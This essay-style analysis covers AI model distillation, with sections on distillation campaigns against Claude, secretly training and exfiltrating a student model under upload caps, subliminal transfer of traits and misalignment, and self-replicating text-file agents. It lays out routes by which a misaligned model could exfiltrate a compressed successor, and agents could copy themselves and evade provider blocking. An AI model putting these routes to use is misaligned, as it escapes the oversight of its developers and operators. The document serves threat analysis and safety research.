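Training a student model to match a teacher reduces either the forward or the reverse KL divergence between their predictions. The forward version gives most weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, so it penalises the student for missing them. The reverse version weights each token by the student's own probability. If the teacher predicts a fact correctly but the student assigns the correct token a probability near zero, that token gets almost no weight.

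Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested what this difference does. For facts, they used tables of random digits, which a model can only learn by memorising. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching order. They gave one teacher extra facts and another the extra skill, then had each teacher correct the students' own attempts, using reverse KL.

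Across four small models, student models trained by the skilled teacher solved an average of 79 percent of problems with a structure they had never seen, compared with under 1 percent for students of a teacher without the skill. Students of the knowledgeable teacher got only 13 percent of the new facts right, but switching to forward KL restored much of the missing knowledge. On real tests, reverse KL raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

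An outsider who trains a student model on a commercial model's answers is in effect using forward KL, because tokens appear in the answers in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. The student can learn facts this way, but only those the answers mention. But *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that distillation midway through a model's training, with either version of KL, improved reasoning and weakened recall compared with ordinary training on text.

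A distilled model's loss of character is easier to miss than its loss of knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model can match its teacher's headline score but differ in what it refuses to do or in how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) make the same point about truthfulness and ethics in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, though their students had at most 1.2 billion parameters and some were from the old GPT-2 family.

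*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The difference in toxic answers was smaller, at 20.3 percent compared with 17.7 percent. These results show that distillation changes a model's behaviour, but they don't measure how closely a distilled model resembles its teacher.

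### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of trying to distill Claude by collecting over 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mainly wanted to copy its skill at coding, using tools and working as an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

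The later figures are much larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The periods overlap, so either the traffic surged over the summer or Anthropic had missed much of it at first. Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

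None of this required stealing weights. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output (a guess), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.2 TB of plain text at four bytes per token, roughly four-fifths of the size of GLM-5.2 at 16 bits. The total hardly matters because the text left as answers to apparent customers, and a cap on outgoing data can't block those answers without also stopping the service.

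It's less clear how much the students gained. Anthropic says its own experiments found large improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from answers that barely mention those subjects. It also says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has an interest in this argument, and it published no results that would let outsiders check the size of the gain.

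It also says Alibaba used the transcripts for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Palisade published its tests of Qwen3.6-27B in May, so exchanges from later months can't explain that model's ability to copy itself. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged that distillation from Claude clearly explains some of the gains in Moonshot's Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of them. The model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, explains many of them.

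### Distilling in secret inside a data centre

A thief who controls a developer's servers but can't get 1.5 TB of weights past an upload limit might train a small student model there and send that out instead. Greenblatt considered this when he proposed upload limits in 2024. He thought the training would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many GPUs for a while, and perhaps only some of the developer's GPUs would be suitably connected. The thief would also have to set up the whole training run. They could use the developer's code, but they could also steal that code and use it elsewhere, so the only advantages of training on the developer's servers would be free GPU time and the efficiency of learning from a strong teacher model. Greenblatt concluded that this was not clearly easier than training a new model, unless GPUs had become extremely scarce.

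Training has become much cheaper since then, though by how much is disputed. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for one model became a symbol of the change. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that three US security agencies say the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless.

For a thief, the more important change is that nobody has to start from nothing. A student can start as a good open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-27B. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

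operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training on one billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, that is about 110 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on one eight-GPU server, which also has enough memory. The operators of a data centre with thousands of servers might not notice. But training on 302 billion tokens, the guess above for Alibaba's whole campaign, would occupy the same server for about six months, not counting the computing the teacher model needs to generate the answers.

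So a small secret run now looks easier to hide than Greenblatt expected. His conclusion still holds for most thieves, because the same run costs only $300 to $400 on rented H100s. The only thing they can't get elsewhere is the teacher's answers, and it makes more sense to send those out or collect them as a customer. The argument is weaker for a misaligned model that has no hardware outside. It might have to train its student where it is, and sending out a 13.5 GB student would then take about three hours under a cap of 100 GB a day.

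### How fast smaller and open models catch up

Anyone who only wants a frontier model's abilities can also wait for an open-weight model to match them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

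The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six, because it does better on tests than in practical use. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison based on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train for. Overall, the lag seems to be three to six months, and somewhat more on unfamiliar work.

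A thief doesn't need to steal these open models, but the best of them are large. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts Kimi K3 at about 1.56 TB, even at roughly 4 bits per parameter, and says that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 GPUs or similar chips. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on an index, 10 points below the overall leader. The best one for a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader. Because anyone may download these models, Leaving and Keeping no longer matter for them, but Running still does.

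Small models improve quickly too. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming GPU, which costs under $2,500 and has about 32 GB of memory, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. If the pattern holds, abilities that need a 1.5 TB file this year will fit into about a fiftieth of that space next year.

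Capping outgoing data and recomputing answers could together stretch the theft of a 1 TB model to 200 days. By then, the thief could probably download an equally capable open-weight model for free, which makes slow theft much less attractive.

But frontier models keep improving too, and there is reason to expect them to keep some lead over small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the same reasoning skill fits into smaller models over time, but the number of facts a model can store depends on its total parameters and hasn't improved for a given size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also found that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same amount to a model's recall score. A small model can look facts up if it has a network connection or a local library, but it first has to identify what it needs to look up.

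Whether large models' remaining lead over small ones matters depends on the use. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as breaking into an old, unpatched server, a small model is enough once it can do the task. But a company competing with frontier models, or an attacker whose targets use the newest models for defence, will continue to need a large model, so size will remain just as much of an obstacle.

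### Passing on goals and character

A stand-in with the same abilities could still have quite different goals. One surprising finding is that goals can pass from teacher to student through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Clark, in *Import AI 425*, describes the 2025 study that named this "subliminal learning". Researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme, the organisation Truthful AI and elsewhere did the following:

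1. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of a particular animal, by instruction or by training.
2. They had it continue sequences of numbers.
3. They removed badly formatted answers and, in some tests, anything that might hint at the trait.
4. They trained a student on the remaining numbers, starting from the same base model as the teacher.

The students picked up the teacher's preference, although they had seen only numbers. Students also picked up misalignment from a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

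The effect depended on the two models sharing a base. Data from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one built on Qwen2.5. The researchers' explanation is that if the student has nearly the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher on any subject moves all its weights towards the teacher's, which also changes its answers on other subjects. The same training doesn't move the weights of a student with a different base towards the teacher's.

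Later work mostly supports this condition, with exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2 percent of answers, compared with 2 percent before training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 percent. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as ordinary conversations do.

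Students can inherit more than simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58 percent of episodes, compared with 11 percent for the base model. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of training with small adapters, and notes that students inherit the trait only sometimes.

This research does not guarantee that a model seeking a successor with the same goals would get one. The experiments measured only a few chosen traits, and a student that inherits a love of cats may differ from its teacher in everything else. If Alibaba trains a Qwen model on Claude's answers, hidden traits should pass weakly if at all, because the two are built on different base models.

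But the research doesn't rule out a faithful successor either. A teacher model can pass on its goals by writing text that expresses them, and this doesn't require the student to share its base model. Hidden transmission is most likely to work inside the developer's own company, where new models may start from the same base as old ones and train on their outputs. A model's traits could then survive without any copy of it leaving the company, and filtering the training data might not prevent this.

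A compressed copy is the most likely substitute to keep the original's character, because it is made from the same weights. Light quantization probably preserves most of that character. Heavy compression is less likely to, because the public text used to restore the model's knowledge contains nothing specific to its character. Using the original model's answers instead would probably work better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

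Instructions are the easiest way to carry a model's character over to another model. In Palisade's experiment, Claude and GPT installed Qwen, and in Anthropic's, GLM-5.2 installed Llama. Neither experiment tested whether the installed model would pursue the first model's goals, but anyone could add a page of instructions describing those goals. A simple instruction is enough to give a model a love of cats. But *Beyond Owls* deals with tendencies too complex for a simple instruction to produce, and a model may have habits it can't describe. The new model may also refuse or misunderstand the instructions, and it already has a character of its own.

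### Agents made of text files

Some agents already consist of little more than such instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, turns a language model into an agent that can work for long periods. The program is free to download, and the model runs on a provider's servers. Each agent is distinguished from others by a few text files, about 50 KB in all, that describe its personality and aims. Whenever the agent has to decide what to do, the program sends these files and the recent history to the model and carries out the reply.

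To copy itself, such an agent has to rent a server, install the program, copy its files and start it. One name for an agent that does this without its owner's control is "personality self-replicator". Its files are about 30 million times smaller than the weights of GLM-5.2 at 16 bits. Even with a megabyte of notes and history, they would take about a second to send over a slow home connection. Current models can do all the technical steps, and the server needs no GPU. To a hosting company, the agent looks like any other website that uses AI.

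The agents would probably cause harm similar to that of computer viruses, through scams, spam and stolen computing time, and much less harm than an escaped frontier model could. But they might be hard to get rid of. Copies would differ slightly as their files changed, and those better at spreading would become more common. Even ordinary malware can be persistent, as when police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet in 2021 and it was spreading again within a year.

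There are good reasons to doubt that this is close. Much of the excitement about OpenClaw came from posts on a social network for agents, and it was often impossible to tell whether a person had written or prompted them. Nobody has measured well how reliably such agents work over weeks. They would also have to pay for the server and the model. Free hosting and an owner's saved payment card would help for a while, but many early attempts to have agents earn their own money failed.

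The agents' main weakness is that they depend on a provider. A company that recognises their requests can block them, which makes the files useless. Anthropic's experience with distillation shows that this takes effort. It found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those it banned. But those networks served companies with money and staff, and the volume of their requests drew attention. A single agent would send far fewer requests, so it would be harder to spot but easier to block permanently once detected.

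An agent can avoid the provider by switching to an open-weight model. unwire.hk describes a similar case, a surveillance platform in Mali that a consultant had developed with Claude's help. The platform ran on local models, so blocking the consultant's account didn't affect it. After switching, an agent would keep its text files but lose the original model's abilities, and it would need a GPU again. To stay near the frontier, it would need a whole server or more.
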